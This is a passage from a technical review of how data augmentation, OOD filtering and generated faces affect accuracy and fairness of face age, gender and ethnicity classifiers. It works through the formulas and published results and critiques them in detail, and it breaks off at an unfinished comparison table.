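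Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, strengthened the cropping by lowering the smallest permitted crop from 100% of the picture to 8%, and averaged the results of 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. In a statistical test, 4.5% of classes gained nothing from the crops. That share was 1.0% for a vision transformer and 0.1% for ConvNeXt, both newer designs, so the problem depends partly on the network.

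The harm can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the weights of the ImageNet networks and trained only a new final layer on iNaturalist, a collection with 10,000 classes. Random cropping during the ImageNet training cut accuracy on one iNaturalist class from 70% to 30%. Many face models also start from ImageNet, so they could carry weaknesses from a training stage that their developers never checked.

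Balestriero and colleagues give a general reason for such losses. Let $f^*(x)$ be the right answer for picture $x$, and let $T(x)$ be an altered copy. The alteration preserves the label if

$$f^*(T(x)) = f^*(x)$$

If some copies violate this condition and the network still fits every training label perfectly, it must have learned something other than $f^*$. Whether the condition holds depends on the class. A small crop from a photograph of a zebra still looks like a zebra, but one from a photograph of an academic gown may show only black cloth.

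Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced the losses to confusion between classes. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". After training on many such crops, the network predicts "car" for pictures of wheels, so its accuracy on "wheel" falls. Among the confusions they examined in the worst-affected classes, about 53% were between similar kinds of object, such as a frying pan and a wok, and 21% were between objects that often appear together. Another 16% were between practically identical classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and 10% were between unrelated objects.

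Much of the reported damage came from ImageNet's labeling, which gives each picture one official label even though several may be correct. When Kirichenko and colleagues accepted any correct label, the 50 worst-hit classes lost about 1 point of accuracy on average instead of 5, and barn spiders did best under the strongest cropping. But 37 classes still lost more than 4 points.

Classes with fewer training images seem to be more vulnerable. ImageNet has 104 such classes, and 21% of them were among the worst affected. If the worst affected are the 50 classes with the largest losses under each kind of label, they make up at most 10% of all classes, so the classes with fewer images appear among them at least twice as often as expected by chance.

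### Which class to treat

The car and wheel example suggests a remedy that is easy to get backwards. Balestriero and colleagues had tried removing augmentation from the classes that lost accuracy, and those classes got worse. Kirichenko and colleagues instead reduced augmentation for the classes that *attracted* the mistakes, in three steps:

1. Train networks at several cropping strengths and count, for each class, the false positives (other pictures that the network puts in the class) and the false negatives (pictures of the class that it misses).
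2. Pick the 50 classes whose false positives grew most under strong cropping.
3. Give each of these classes the cropping strength at which its false positives and false negatives add up to the fewest, keep strong cropping for the rest, and train again.

The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | All classes | 50 worst-hit classes | Other 950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.79 | 53.93 | 77.99 |
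| Mild crops for every class | 74.65 | 59.11 | 75.47 |
| No random crops for the classes that lost accuracy | 76.11 | 43.02 | 77.85 |
| Milder crops for the 50 classes that attracted mistakes | 76.68 | 56.34 | 77.75 |

On the worst-hit classes, strong cropping scored 5.2 points lower than mild cropping. The targeted version recovered 2.4 of those points and lowered the overall score by 0.1 points. Removing random crops from those classes lowered their score by 11 points, probably because the network was then trained on close-ups only under other classes' labels.

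Enlarging small groups with altered copies can add a false pattern to the training data. For example, if only the oldest faces have rotated and recoloured copies, the network may learn to treat a tilted or tinted picture as a sign of old age.

Mixing pictures has similar side effects. Lee, Lee and Kim (2023) found in *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation Are Class Dependent* that Mixup raised average ImageNet accuracy from 76.89% to 77.75% but lowered it for 332 of the 1,000 classes. CutMix raised the average to 78.52% but lowered accuracy for 225 classes. Leaving a random tenth of the training batches unmixed reduced the number of harmed classes to 316 for Mixup and 187 for CutMix, and slightly raised average accuracy. The harmed classes lost about two points on average, which is one of ImageNet's 50 test pictures per class, so some of these losses are probably noise.

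Augmentation isn't the only cause of unequal accuracy, and it doesn't always make the inequality worse. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that gaps between classes are a general result of training for average accuracy. In their ordinary ImageNet training, adding random crops narrowed the range of class accuracies by 3 points. On four smaller collections it widened the range by 0.5 to 1 point, which is within the variation between their runs. Their remedy gives classes with low accuracy more weight in the training objective. It raised accuracy on the worst tenth of ImageNet classes from 35.9% to 36.7%, also within the variation between runs.

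None of these experiments used faces or compared demographic groups, but the mechanism plausibly applies to both. For an age estimator that treats each year as a class, neighbouring ages are even more alike than the frying pan and the wok. A darkened photograph of a 60-year-old may hide the wrinkles and look like a 45-year-old, and a network trained to label it 60 may then overestimate the ages of real 45-year-olds. If darkening hides more detail on dark skin than on light skin, these errors will differ by ethnicity.

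### How many copies each cell gets

Cao and colleagues start from a network trained on their curated set of 107,404 images. Their procedure for adding copies has five steps:

1. Work out how many copies to make for each cell (an age combined with an ethnicity or a gender).
2. Make the copies with affine and colour changes.
3. Run every copy through the trained network and give it an OOD score, which says how far it lies from the training data.
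4. Discard the copies that lie furthest away.
5. Draw 20,000 of the remaining copies, spread over the cells, add them to the curated set and train again.

For the first step, let $n_{a,g}$ be the number of images in the cell of age $a$ and group $g$. The number of copies per image is

$$r_{a,g} = \min\left(\left\lceil \frac{\text{median cell size}}{n_{a,g}} \right\rceil,\ \left\lceil \frac{\text{largest cell size}}{\text{mean cell size}} \right\rceil\right)$$

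where the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a cell has 30 images and the median cell has 100. Dividing gives 3.3, so the rule asks for 4 copies of each image. If the largest cell has 350 images and the mean is 120, the cap is 350/120 = 2.9, which rounds up to 3. The cell therefore gets 90 copies.

The cap is a sensible precaution against training the network too often on the same few people. Panić and his co-authors found that repeating each Black face in APPA-REAL about 29 times raised the error for Black faces. However, the cap also keeps the smallest cells small. A cell with 5 images needs 20 copies of each but gets only 3, so it grows to at most 20 images.

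Because the rule rounds up, its ratio is never below 1. If a ratio of 1 means one altered copy, every image gets at least one copy, even in the largest cells, for a total of at least 107,404 copies. That is close to the 100,000 that Cao and colleagues report. Copying every image would also partly prevent the problem of altered pictures appearing only in small cells.

Cao and colleagues say they make the final draw of copies in the same way as they curated the photographs, which suggests similar numbers per cell, but their pseudocode doesn't define the number. If they spread 20,000 copies evenly over 100 ages and three ethnic groups, each cell would receive about 67. A cell with 30 photographs would grow to 97 and one with 300 to 367, which narrows the ratio from 10 to about 4. Altered copies would then make up more than two-thirds of the smaller cell and less than a fifth of the larger one.

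### The OOD score

The score comes from FOOD, a method that Amit, Levy and colleagues (2020) designed to let a classifier, such as one in a self-driving car, recognize pictures unlike anything in its training data. Four of FOOD's five authors also co-wrote the age study.

The method uses the network's penultimate layer, the last one before the output. There the network turns each picture into a list of $d$ numbers, its features, written $z$. Pictures of the same class tend to form a cluster in these features. FOOD describes each cluster as a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in $d$ dimensions with a centre and a shape. For age $c$ with $n_c$ training images, Cao and colleagues compute the centre $\mu_c$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which records how the features vary together:

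$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i \in c}(z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

The log-likelihood of a picture under age $c$ is high when its features lie close to that age's centre:

$$\ell_c(z) = -\frac{1}{2}\left[(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}(z-\mu_c) + \log|\Sigma_c| + d\log 2\pi\right]$$

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) compares the best-fitting age with the $k$ ages that fit next best, a set written $K$:

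$$\text{LLR}(z) = \max_c \ell_c(z) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c \in K}\ell_c(z)$$

A high LLR means the picture fits one age much better than the others. A low LLR means no age fits much better than the others, which Cao and colleagues interpret as a high OOD score, meaning the picture is far from the training data.

Cao and colleagues simplified FOOD in two ways. They calculate the centres and covariances of the Gaussians once, without the further 15 passes of training through the data that FOOD does after adding the Gaussians. They also compare the best class with the average of only the top $k$, rather than of *all* the others, and don't state $k$. The top $k$ for a face that looks 34 are probably 33, 35 and their neighbours. Those ages have nearly the same features, so the LLR will be small even for an ordinary photograph.

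The score measures how clearly a picture points to one age, which is only loosely related to how far the picture lies from the training data. Suppose there is a single feature, ages 20, 40 and 60 have their centres at 0, 5 and 10, each age has a variance of 1, and $k = 1$. A picture at 0.5 has an LLR of 10. A picture at 2.5, halfway between ages 20 and 40, has an LLR of 0, and the filter would discard it. A picture at −20 lies far from all the training data, yet its LLR is 112.5. Real networks have thousands of features and differently shaped clusters, and Amit and colleagues report strong results at detecting unfamiliar pictures. But their tests used collections of house numbers and everyday objects, whose classes are much more distinct than neighbouring ages.

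### Ages with too few images

The formula for $\ell_c$ uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, and a matrix estimated from $n$ images has no inverse unless $n$ is greater than the number of features $d$. The standard versions of the four networks that Cao and colleagues used have 1,024 features (DenseNet-121), 2,048 (ResNet-50) or 4,096 (AlexNet and the VGG-16 network behind DEX-VGG). The curated set averages about 1,070 images per year of age, so an age with the average number of images has too few to compute $\ell_c$ for three of the four networks. The old ages have far fewer images than average.

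FOOD avoids this by using diagonal covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies but not how features vary together. For ResNet-50, it estimates 2,048 numbers per age instead of 2.1 million. Cao and colleagues print the formula for the full matrix and don't mention this simplification, but they probably use it too, because Amit and colleagues also print the full formula while saying in the text that they use diagonal matrices.

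A diagonal matrix makes the calculation possible but doesn't make it reliable for scarce ages. If no face of a certain age activates a particular feature, the variance of that feature is zero and the formula divides by zero, unless the software adds a small constant. The cluster is also too tight when there are few images. If each feature follows a bell curve, the average squared distance of a *new* face from the centre, measured in units of the estimated variance, is

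$$\frac{n+1}{n-3}$$

instead of about 1. With 1,000 images this is 1.004. With 12 images it is 1.44. The square root of 1.44 is 1.2, so an ordinary new face of that age looks about 20% further out than it should. A copy resembles a face that the network has already seen, so the error for copies should be smaller, but it works against the ages that most need them.

### Whose copies the filter discards

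The filter never removes an original photograph, but it can remove copies that a small cell needs. It applies one cut-off to all copies instead of a separate one for each cell.

The filter uses one Gaussian for all faces of the same age. If most of the images at age 85 are of White people, the centre lies near White faces, and a Black 85-year-old's photograph may get a low LLR because few people like her are in the data. The filter would then treat altered copies of it like badly distorted ones. Suppose one group supplies 5% of the copies, LLRs in each group follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, and this group's average is one standard deviation lower. Discarding the lowest 5% of all copies would then remove about 23% of its copies and 4% of everyone else's.

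The filter could discard a larger share of some groups' copies than of others'. Curation reduces this risk at the ages where it balanced the groups, so the risk is greatest at the old ages where it didn't. Cao and colleagues don't report which groups the discarded copies came from. Ranking copies within each cell and discarding the lowest-ranked 5% of each would prevent any group from losing more than its share.

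### The filter experiments

To test the filter, Cao and colleagues made 100,000 copies, selected 20,000 of them under each of four rules, and added each selection to the 107,404 curated images. They retrained four networks (AlexNet, DEX-VGG, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) each time and averaged the results. They measured MAE on CACD and on a 60,000-image version of AFAD, neither of which they used for training. It isn't clear which photographs they used to compute the fairness scores. They can't have computed the ethnicity score on AFAD, because its faces are nearly all Asian.

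In the table, a quantile of 0.05 marks the point below which the lowest 5% of LLRs fall.

| Copies added | CACD MAE (years) | AFAD MAE (years) | Fairness score, ethnicity | Fairness score, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 7.11 | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| Any copies, no filter | 4.65 | 7.08 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the lowest LLRs (0.05–1.00) | 4.53 | 7.01 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| Without the lowest or highest (0.05–0.95) | 4.64 | 7.05 | 69.5 | 78.0 |
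| Only the lowest and highest | 4.62 | 7.03 | 67.0 | 80.0 |

Unfiltered copies improved accuracy slightly but lowered the fairness scores by 1.5 points for ethnicity and 6 for gender. Removing the copies with the lowest LLRs gave the highest ethnicity score and the lowest MAE on both collections. Compared with using no copies, this reduced MAE by 0.24 years on CACD and 0.10 years on AFAD, but the gender score was still a point lower.

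Cao and colleagues conclude that copies far from the training data harm the network. They describe the setting that keeps only the copies with the lowest and highest LLRs as worse than every other filter setting. This is true for ethnicity, but the setting has a lower MAE than three of the other four rows on both collections, and its gender score ties with the best setting that uses copies. If the lowest-LLR copies reduced accuracy, a selection with many of them should have had the highest error.

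The number of copies is also a problem, because the lowest 5% and highest 5% of 100,000 copies total 10,000, which isn't enough to select 20,000. This may be because the quantiles describe the training photographs instead of the copies. The column is headed "Trained LLR Range", and FOOD sets its own cut-off from the LLRs of familiar images. In that case, the filter removes every copy that scores lower than 95% of the photographs do, which could be many more than 5% of the copies.

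The differences between the rows are probably mostly noise. If the filter removes 5% of the copies, a random selection of 20,000 contains only about 1,000 that it would discard. That is less than 1% of the training set, yet the gender score rose by 5 points and the ethnicity score by 4.5 when they were removed. Excluding the copies with the highest LLRs, which look almost the same as their originals, then lowered the ethnicity score by 4 points, and near-duplicates are unlikely to matter that much. The settings also use different random selections, and two selections of 20,000 from 100,000 share only about 4,000 copies.

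The same 107,404 images, without altered copies, scored 67.5 for ethnicity in the curation experiment and 70.5 in the filter experiment, which gives a rough idea of the size of this noise. Cao and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is as large as the improvement they credit to filtered copies.

The MAE results look more consistent, with the five rows ranking in the same order on CACD and AFAD. But the same trained networks produced both columns, so a lucky training run would show up in both. CACD also contains nobody over 62, so it can't show whether copies help at the oldest ages, where the cells are smallest. Training each setting five times from different random starts would show whether the filter has an effect, and reporting the MAE by group and age would show which groups and ages it affects.

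### Types of alteration

Cao and colleagues also compared three ways of making the copies. Their own, which they call fine-grained, uses affine and colour changes within limits they set by trial. The other two are AutoAugment, a published set of combined alterations, and the alterations used in SimCLR, a method that trains networks to recognize two altered versions of one picture as the same.

| Type of copies | CACD MAE (years) | AFAD MAE (years) | Fairness score, ethnicity | Fairness score, gender |
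|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.77 | 7.11 | 70.5 | 81.0 |
| Fine-grained | 4.53 | 7.01 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| AutoAugment | 5.04 | 7.30 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| SimCLR | 4.58 | 7.04 | 72.0 | 69.0 |

The fine-grained row is the same as the best row of the filter table, so the fine-grained copies had passed the filter. Cao and colleagues don't say whether they also filtered the other two types.

Networks trained with AutoAugment copies did worse on all four measures than networks trained without copies. SimCLR's alterations were nearly as good as the fine-grained ones on accuracy and the ethnicity score but lowered the gender score by 12 points, the largest change in either table. No type of copy improved the gender score. A developer who judged the SimCLR copies by MAE alone would have accepted them and probably widened the gap between men and women.

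### The comparison with Amazon and Microsoft

Finally, Cao and colleagues compared their best network with DEX-VGG, an earlier academic method, and with the cloud age estimation services that Amazon and Microsoft sold.

| System | CACD MAE (years) | AFAD MAE (years) | Fairness score, ethnicity | Fairness score, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues (DenseNet-121) | 4.13 | 6.75 | 77.0 | 88.0 |
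| DEX-VGG | 6.24 | 9.70 | 24.0 | 57.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4.17 | 7.58 | 34.0 | 56.8 |
| Amazon AWS | 5.57 | 9.91 | 13.0 | 30.5 |

Their paper's conclusion describes the system as predicting age across ethnic groups "up to 4.92 times more accurate" than the commercial ones. That figure comes from the ethnicity fairness scores, which were 77 for their system and 13 for Amazon's. The first is 5.92 times the second, an increase of 4.92 times. The score ignores how far predictions are from true ages, so it can't support a claim about accuracy.

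The lead in accuracy is much smaller. The improvements reported in the abstract, 31.88% over Amazon and 10.95% over Microsoft, both come from AFAD, the collection of Asian faces. On CACD, the improvement over Amazon was 26%, but Microsoft's MAE was 4.17 years against 4.13 for the paper's model, a difference of about two weeks.

Several choices favoured the academic system. Cao and colleagues picked DenseNet-121 because it did best of their four networks. With the same training data, the four networks' average MAE on CACD was 4.53 years, worse than Microsoft's. They also chose the type of copy and the filter by their results on CACD and AFAD, which they then used for the comparison. CACD isn't fully independent either, because some of its pictures are in UTKFace and so may be in the curated set. If the fairness scores come from held-out photographs from the four curated sources, the network,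 unlike the commercial systems, was tested on familiar kinds of picture. Cross-dataset tests on those sources had shown that this familiarity matters a lot.

Scoring Amazon's service on the midpoints of its age ranges put it at a further disadvantage, because wide ranges can produce a large MAE even if they all contain the true age.

Even so, the gap between fairness scores of 77 and 34 is too wide for the choice of network to explain fully. The commercial systems probably predicted different average ages for different ethnic groups on these photographs. The scores don't show which groups the systems judged too old or too young, or by how much.

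Researchers can no longer repeat Microsoft's side of the comparison. In June 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw the features of its face service that inferred age, gender and emotion. New customers lost access immediately, and existing customers had until June 2023. Amazon's Rekognition service was still returning age ranges in 2025. Amazon extended its moratorium on police use of Rekognition indefinitely in 2021, but the moratorium covered matching faces to identities, so age estimation remained available to other customers.

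## Generated and edited faces as training data

A rotated or recoloured photograph still shows the same person, so a network can't learn from such copies how other people in a scarce group look. Image generators can produce faces that are not in the collection. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of networks trained together, one to make pictures from random numbers and the other to distinguish those pictures from real ones. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in small steps until a picture remains. A flow model moves random points along smooth paths until their distribution matches that of the training data.

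Developers use generators either to edit a face so that one attribute changes and the rest stays the same, or to create faces of people who don't exist. In many of the experiments, models predicted whether someone was smiling or had blond hair, not their age, gender or ethnicity. The same methods apply to those attributes, but the gains don't always carry over.

### Mirroring a face across one attribute

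A GAN turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a face. Similar vectors give similar faces, and moving a vector in one direction may add glasses or lengthen the hair. However, a direction rarely changes only one feature. If people with glasses often wear hats in the training photographs, the direction that adds glasses tends to add a hat too.

Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, correct for this. They distinguish the target attribute, which the classifier should predict, from the protected attribute, which should not affect its answer. Their procedure has five steps:

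1. Train a GAN on the original photographs.
2. Train ordinary classifiers for both attributes on the same photographs, and use them to label 10,000 generated faces.
3. For each attribute, fit a flat boundary in the latent space that separates the vectors of faces with the attribute from those without it.
4. Draw random latent vectors, and compute for each one a partner with the same target score and the opposite protected score.
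5. Generate both faces, give both the target label that the classifier assigned to the first, and add them to the real photographs.

Let $w_t$ and $w_g$ be the unit vectors at right angles to the target and protected boundaries, and $b_t$ and $b_g$ their intercepts. A vector $z$ has the target score $w_t^\top z + b_t$ and the protected score $w_g^\top z + b_g$, and the sign of a score says which side of the boundary $z$ is on. The partner $z'$ must satisfy

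$$w_t^\top z' = w_t^\top z, \qquad w_g^\top z' + b_g = -(w_g^\top z + b_g)$$

Infinitely many vectors do. The closest to $z$ has the form $z' = z + \alpha w_t + \beta w_g$. Write $c = w_g^\top w_t$ for the overlap between the two directions. The target condition gives $\alpha + \beta c = 0$, so $\alpha = -\beta c$. Substituting this into the protected condition gives $\beta(1 - c^2) = -2(w_g^\top z + b_g)$, and therefore

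$$z' = z - 2\,\frac{w_g^\top z + b_g}{1 - c^2}\,(w_g - c\,w_t)$$

A two-dimensional example has $w_t = (1, 0)$, $w_g = (0.6, 0.8)$ and zero intercepts, so the overlap is 0.6. The point $(1, 1)$ has a target score of 1 and a protected score of 1.4. The formula subtracts $2 \times 1.4 / 0.64 \times (0, 0.8) = (0, 3.5)$, so the partner is $(1, -2.5)$. Its target score is still 1, and its protected score is $0.6 - 2.0 = -1.4$. An ordinary reflection across the protected boundary would have moved the point to $(-0.68, -1.24)$, which also changes the sign of the target score. In the example with hats and glasses, the hat would have disappeared along with the glasses.

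The vector must move $2|w_g^\top z + b_g| / \sqrt{1 - c^2}$, a distance that grows as the two directions become more alike. With an overlap of 0.95 instead of 0.6, the same point would move 9.0 units instead of 3.5, probably into a region where the GAN had few training faces. The method may therefore work worst where the attributes are most strongly linked, which is consistent with the results.

Ramaswamy and colleagues added 160,000 pairs of generated faces to 162,770 real training photographs from CelebA. They predicted 26 attributes, such as hair colour, smiling and glasses, and compared the results for men and women. For the 14 attributes that annotators had labelled consistently for both sexes, the gap between men's and women's false negative rates fell from 16.7 points to 13.9, while average precision, a summary of accuracy, fell from 83.9 to 83.0. The gaps have margins of error of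 about five points. Where the sex with more positive examples of an attribute supplied less than 70% of them, the gap was 6.0 points, slightly smaller than the 7.0 from training a separate classifier for each sex. For more skewed attributes, the gap was 23.9 points, compared with 14.9 for separate classifiers.

The target closest to age estimation was CelebA's label "Young", for which the gap between the sexes narrowed by 0.8 points and average precision fell by 0.2. The label is a poor guide to age, because Ramaswamy and colleagues found that some men labelled young looked older than some women labelled not young.

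### Finding the direction without group labels

The mirroring method requires labels for the protected attribute and knowing in advance which attribute is causing the bias. *Distributionally Generative Augmentation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that needs neither. It relies on the fact that a boundary fitted to skewed data is itself skewed. If most smiling faces in the collection are women's, the direction that adds a smile also makes the face more feminine.

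One method fits the boundary for the target attribute twice, with a weak and a strong penalty on large weights. Each fit gives a direction, and the two directions mix the target and the hidden attribute in different proportions, so subtracting one from the other can cancel the target. For example, suppose the target is the smile and the hidden attribute is gender. If the two directions are $(1, 0.2)$ and $(1, 0.6)$, with the smile first and gender second, their difference is $(0, 0.4)$, which changes gender but not the smile.

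In practice nobody knows the right proportions, so Zhang and colleagues tried eleven. For each, they edited 100 training images in both directions and used CLIP, the image-and-text model, to check whether the edits had preserved the smile. The best proportion preserved it in 84.5% of the edited images. CLIP makes mistakes, but a fair number of the edits probably did change the smile.

They then made two versions of every training face by shifting it random amounts in opposite ways along the combined direction, and trained a network to produce similar representations of both. After that, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output, using the target labels.

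The training sets were deliberately skewed. In the UTKFace experiment, for example, 90% of the 10,000 images followed a pattern that linked gender to ethnicity. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The "worst cell" is the combination of true class and group with the lowest accuracy.

| Predicted attribute | Groups | Worst cell, ordinary training | Worst cell, edited faces | All faces, ordinary training | All faces, edited faces |
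|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (UTKFace) | White, not White | 83.5 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 92.7 |
| Gender (CelebA) | Young, not young | 92.8 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| "Young" (CelebA) | Men, women | 42.0 | 51.3 | 77.7 | 80.0 |
| Smiling (CelebA) | Men, women | 70.1 | 81.9 | 88.2 | 88.4 |
| Blond hair (CelebA) | Men, women | 73.3 | 74.5 | 84.2 | 84.5 |

The UTKFace row is the best evidence in this section that editing can help with one of the three tasks. The worst cell gained 5.5 points and overall accuracy rose, so editing did more than lower accuracy for the groups that were doing better, although the other cells' results would be needed to check whether any group got worse. The gain for "Young" is larger, but 51.3% accuracy on a question with two answers is close to guessing.

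The method still needs some outside information, from CLIP or a few human judgements, to choose the proportions, and CLIP has its own biases.

### Variants of a face in a gender classifier

Ramachandran and Rattani (2022), in *Deep Generative Views to Mitigate Gender Classification Bias Across Gender-Race Groups*, also train a network to treat versions of a face alike, but they don't aim the edits at any particular attribute. They trained a GAN on FairFace and a second network that finds a photograph's latent vector. They then made 56 variants of each photograph by moving its vector random distances along directions computed from the GAN's weights, and discarded any variant in which a face detector found no face.

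The variants have no gender label of their own. The training objective for photograph $x_i$ is

$$L = L_{\text{cls}}(x_i) + \alpha \sum_{j} D\big(h(x_i),\ h(x_{ij})\big)$$

where $L_{\text{cls}}$ is the usual penalty for a wrong gender, $h$ is the network's internal description of a picture, $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th variant, $D$ measures how far apart two descriptions are, and $\alpha$ was 2. The final networks used seven variants per photograph. Nobody controls what the random directions change. If a variant happens to look like the other gender, the second term pushes the network to ignore exactly what it should be looking at.

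The table gives the percentage of FairFace test photographs whose gender each network predicted correctly.

| Group | Women, photographs only | Women, with variants | Men, photographs only | Men, with variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89.70 | 91.68 | 91.24 | 91.74 |
| East Asian | 94.95 | 95.08 | 94.08 | 95.62 |
| Indian | 94.50 | 95.94 | 95.88 | 96.41 |
| Latino | 96.02 | 96.63 | 93.06 | 95.08 |
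| Middle Eastern | 95.96 | 95.96 | 97.54 | 97.91 |
| Southeast Asian | 96.18 | 95.59 | 92.93 | 94.29 |
| White | 94.18 | 93.87 | 94.30 | 95.45 |

Accuracy rose for eleven of the fourteen groups, fell by up to 0.6 points for Southeast Asian and White women, and stayed the same for Middle Eastern women. Black women, the group with the lowest accuracy, gained two points. The published accuracies for this group differ by multiples of about 0.13 points, which implies roughly 750 test photographs, so the gain amounts to about 15 photographs. A second training run could easily shift this group's accuracy by a point.

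The improvement mostly didn't transfer to other collections. The standard deviation of the groups' accuracies fell from 0.74 to 0.51 on DiveFace, but rose from 1.96 to 2.26 on UTKFace and was almost unchanged on MORPH, at 7.67 and 7.72. Overall accuracy rose by 0.1 or 0.2 points on each. Choosing a better starting network helped far more. A gender classifier built on CLIP, without any variants, was right for 96.76% of the FairFace test faces, with a standard deviation of 1.10, compared with 94.27% and 2.01 for the first network. Adding variants to the CLIP classifier's training data lowered the standard deviation only to 0.99.

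### Editing a face to fit its label

When a face in the training data doesn't match its label, a developer can correct the label or drop the picture. *DiffInf* (Pal, Wang and Chellappa, 2026) instead edits the face to match the label. For example, if a photograph of an old man is labeled "Young", a diffusion model makes him look younger while keeping him recognizable.

To choose the pictures, they estimate each one's self-influence, which is roughly how hard a picture keeps pulling on the network's weights during training. For picture $i$,

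$$I_i = \sum_{t} \eta_t\, \big\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \ell_i(\theta_t) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\theta_t$ are the weights saved at checkpoint $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that point, and $\nabla_\theta \ell_i$ is the gradient, which points in the direction that would raise the error on picture $i$ fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, and a longer gradient means a stronger pull. Suppose the length of this gradient for a correctly labelled face is 4, 1 and 0.5 at three checkpoints. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, its score is $17.25\eta$. A mislabelled face may never fit, so its gradient might be 4, 3 and 3, for a score of $34\eta$.

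Pal and colleagues edited the 20% of pictures with the highest scores. They balanced keeping the person's identity, keeping the picture realistic and similar to the original, and lowering the predicted chance that the picture would have high influence. They then retrained the classifier from scratch.

The task was to predict age in three bands with gaps between them (0 to 18, 25 to 40, and 50 and over) on FFHQ, a collection of portraits. In the training set, 30% of the labels had been randomly replaced with wrong ones. Training on these labels gave 70.44% accuracy on clean test images, and training on the edited set gave 83.37%. Removing the same high-influence pictures instead of editing them gave 81.23%, more than four-fifths of the gain. When 40% of the labels were wrong, removing pictures did better than editing them, with 77.14% against 75.44%.

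Pal and colleagues write that the top 20% of scores contained nearly all the mislabelled pictures, which is hard to reconcile with this set-up. If 30% of the labels were wrong, the top 20% could hold at most two-thirds of them. Their other figures, such as a quarter of the errors in the top 5%, fit a collection with 20% wrong labels.

The paper has no results by gender or ethnicity, and Pal and colleagues say that the effects on demographic groups need further study. A network does poorly on correctly labelled faces of kinds that are rare in its training data, so these can also have high self-influence. The method would then rewrite genuine photographs of scarce groups. Filtering by OOD score carries the same risk for altered copies. Real labelling errors also aren't spread at random, because automatic labels are less accurate for some groups than for others.

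### Sampling people who don't exist

Editing starts from faces that are already plentiful in the collection or the GAN's output. Karpukhin and colleagues instead built SynthFaces by listing the ages, genders and ethnicities they wanted and generating synthetic people to match.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained a flow model called ID-Flow to produce new face embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, computed by a face recognition network, that describes a person's identity. As a vector, each embedding has length 1, so they all lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere. The training data were the embeddings of about 50,000 people from existing photo collections, labelled with the FairFace classifier.

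ID-Flow moves points along the surface of the sphere. Take a random starting point $e_0$ and a real embedding $e_1$ separated by the angle $\theta$. The shortest path between them is

$$e_t = \frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)\, e_0 + \sin(t\theta)\, e_1}{\sin\theta}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

On a circle, with the two points 90 degrees apart, the path reaches 30 degrees at $t = 1/3$ and 45 degrees at $t = 1/2$. A straight line would cut through the inside of the circle, and its midpoint would have a length of only 0.71, which no real embedding has. The network $v$ learns the direction of travel at each point, given the labels $c$ for age, gender and ethnicity, by minimizing

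$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert v(e_t, c) - \frac{d e_t}{dt} \Big\rVert^2$$

To make a new person, the developers pick the labels and a random point, and follow the network's directions to the end of the path. The full pipeline runs as follows:

1. Sample about 28,000 identities with the labels spread evenly.
2. Render each one as a face with Arc2Face, a diffusion model that turns an identity embedding into a picture.
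3. Remove pictures with extreme colour or detail, about 3,000 in all, since these tend to be black and white, heavily stylized or unnaturally coloured.
4. Show the rest to several vision-language models, which vote on whether each face matches its labels and whether it has visible defects. Drop the failures.
5. In the cells where many faces are nearly alike, remove those that are too similar to another.
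6. Place the remaining 15,000 or so people in everyday scenes with other image generators, using captions that suit their age and gender. Captions don't depend on ethnicity, to avoid building in stereotypes.

The result is 150,000 pictures, about ten per person.

### How filtering undid part of the balance

Karpukhin and colleagues measure balance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even split. If category $k$ holds a share $p_k$ of the faces and there are $K$ categories,

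$$\text{KL} = \sum_{k} p_k \ln (K p_k)$$

which is 0 when every category has the same share.

| Stage | Age | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 0.000108 | 0.000042 | 0.000001 |
| After filtering | 0.121146 | 0.006530 | 0.003619 |

Gender and ethnicity stayed nearly even, but age did not. If the collection uses FairFace's nine age bands, a value of 0.121 could mean, for example, that two bands kept only about a fifth of an even share and the other seven split the rest equally.

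The values before filtering are suspiciously good. Drawing 28,000 labels at random from nine equal age bands would give about 0.00014, so the first row probably counts the ages that the pipeline requested, not the ages that the faces appeared to be. Some of the imbalance in the second row may therefore have existed before filtering, because some faces didn't look their intended age, and the vision-language models only revealed it.

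Removing near-duplicate faces brought back part of the shortage in scarce groups. Near-duplicates were common only for combinations that had been rare in ID-Flow's training data, such as some age and ethnic groups. ID-Flow had generated the requested number of people for these combinations, but it had been trained on too few real examples to make them different from one another.

The filtered collection is still much more even than the photographs it came from. The three values average 0.044 after filtering, against 0.449 for FFHQ.

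A simpler approach would be to prompt a text-to-image model for faces from each demographic group. Karpukhin and colleagues used the diffusion model Flux.2 to generate 1,000 faces from a generic prompt and 1,000 from prompts that cycled through the groups, and generated another 1,000 with ID-Flow.

| Method | Average KL from an even split | Average distance to the most similar other face |
|---|---|---|
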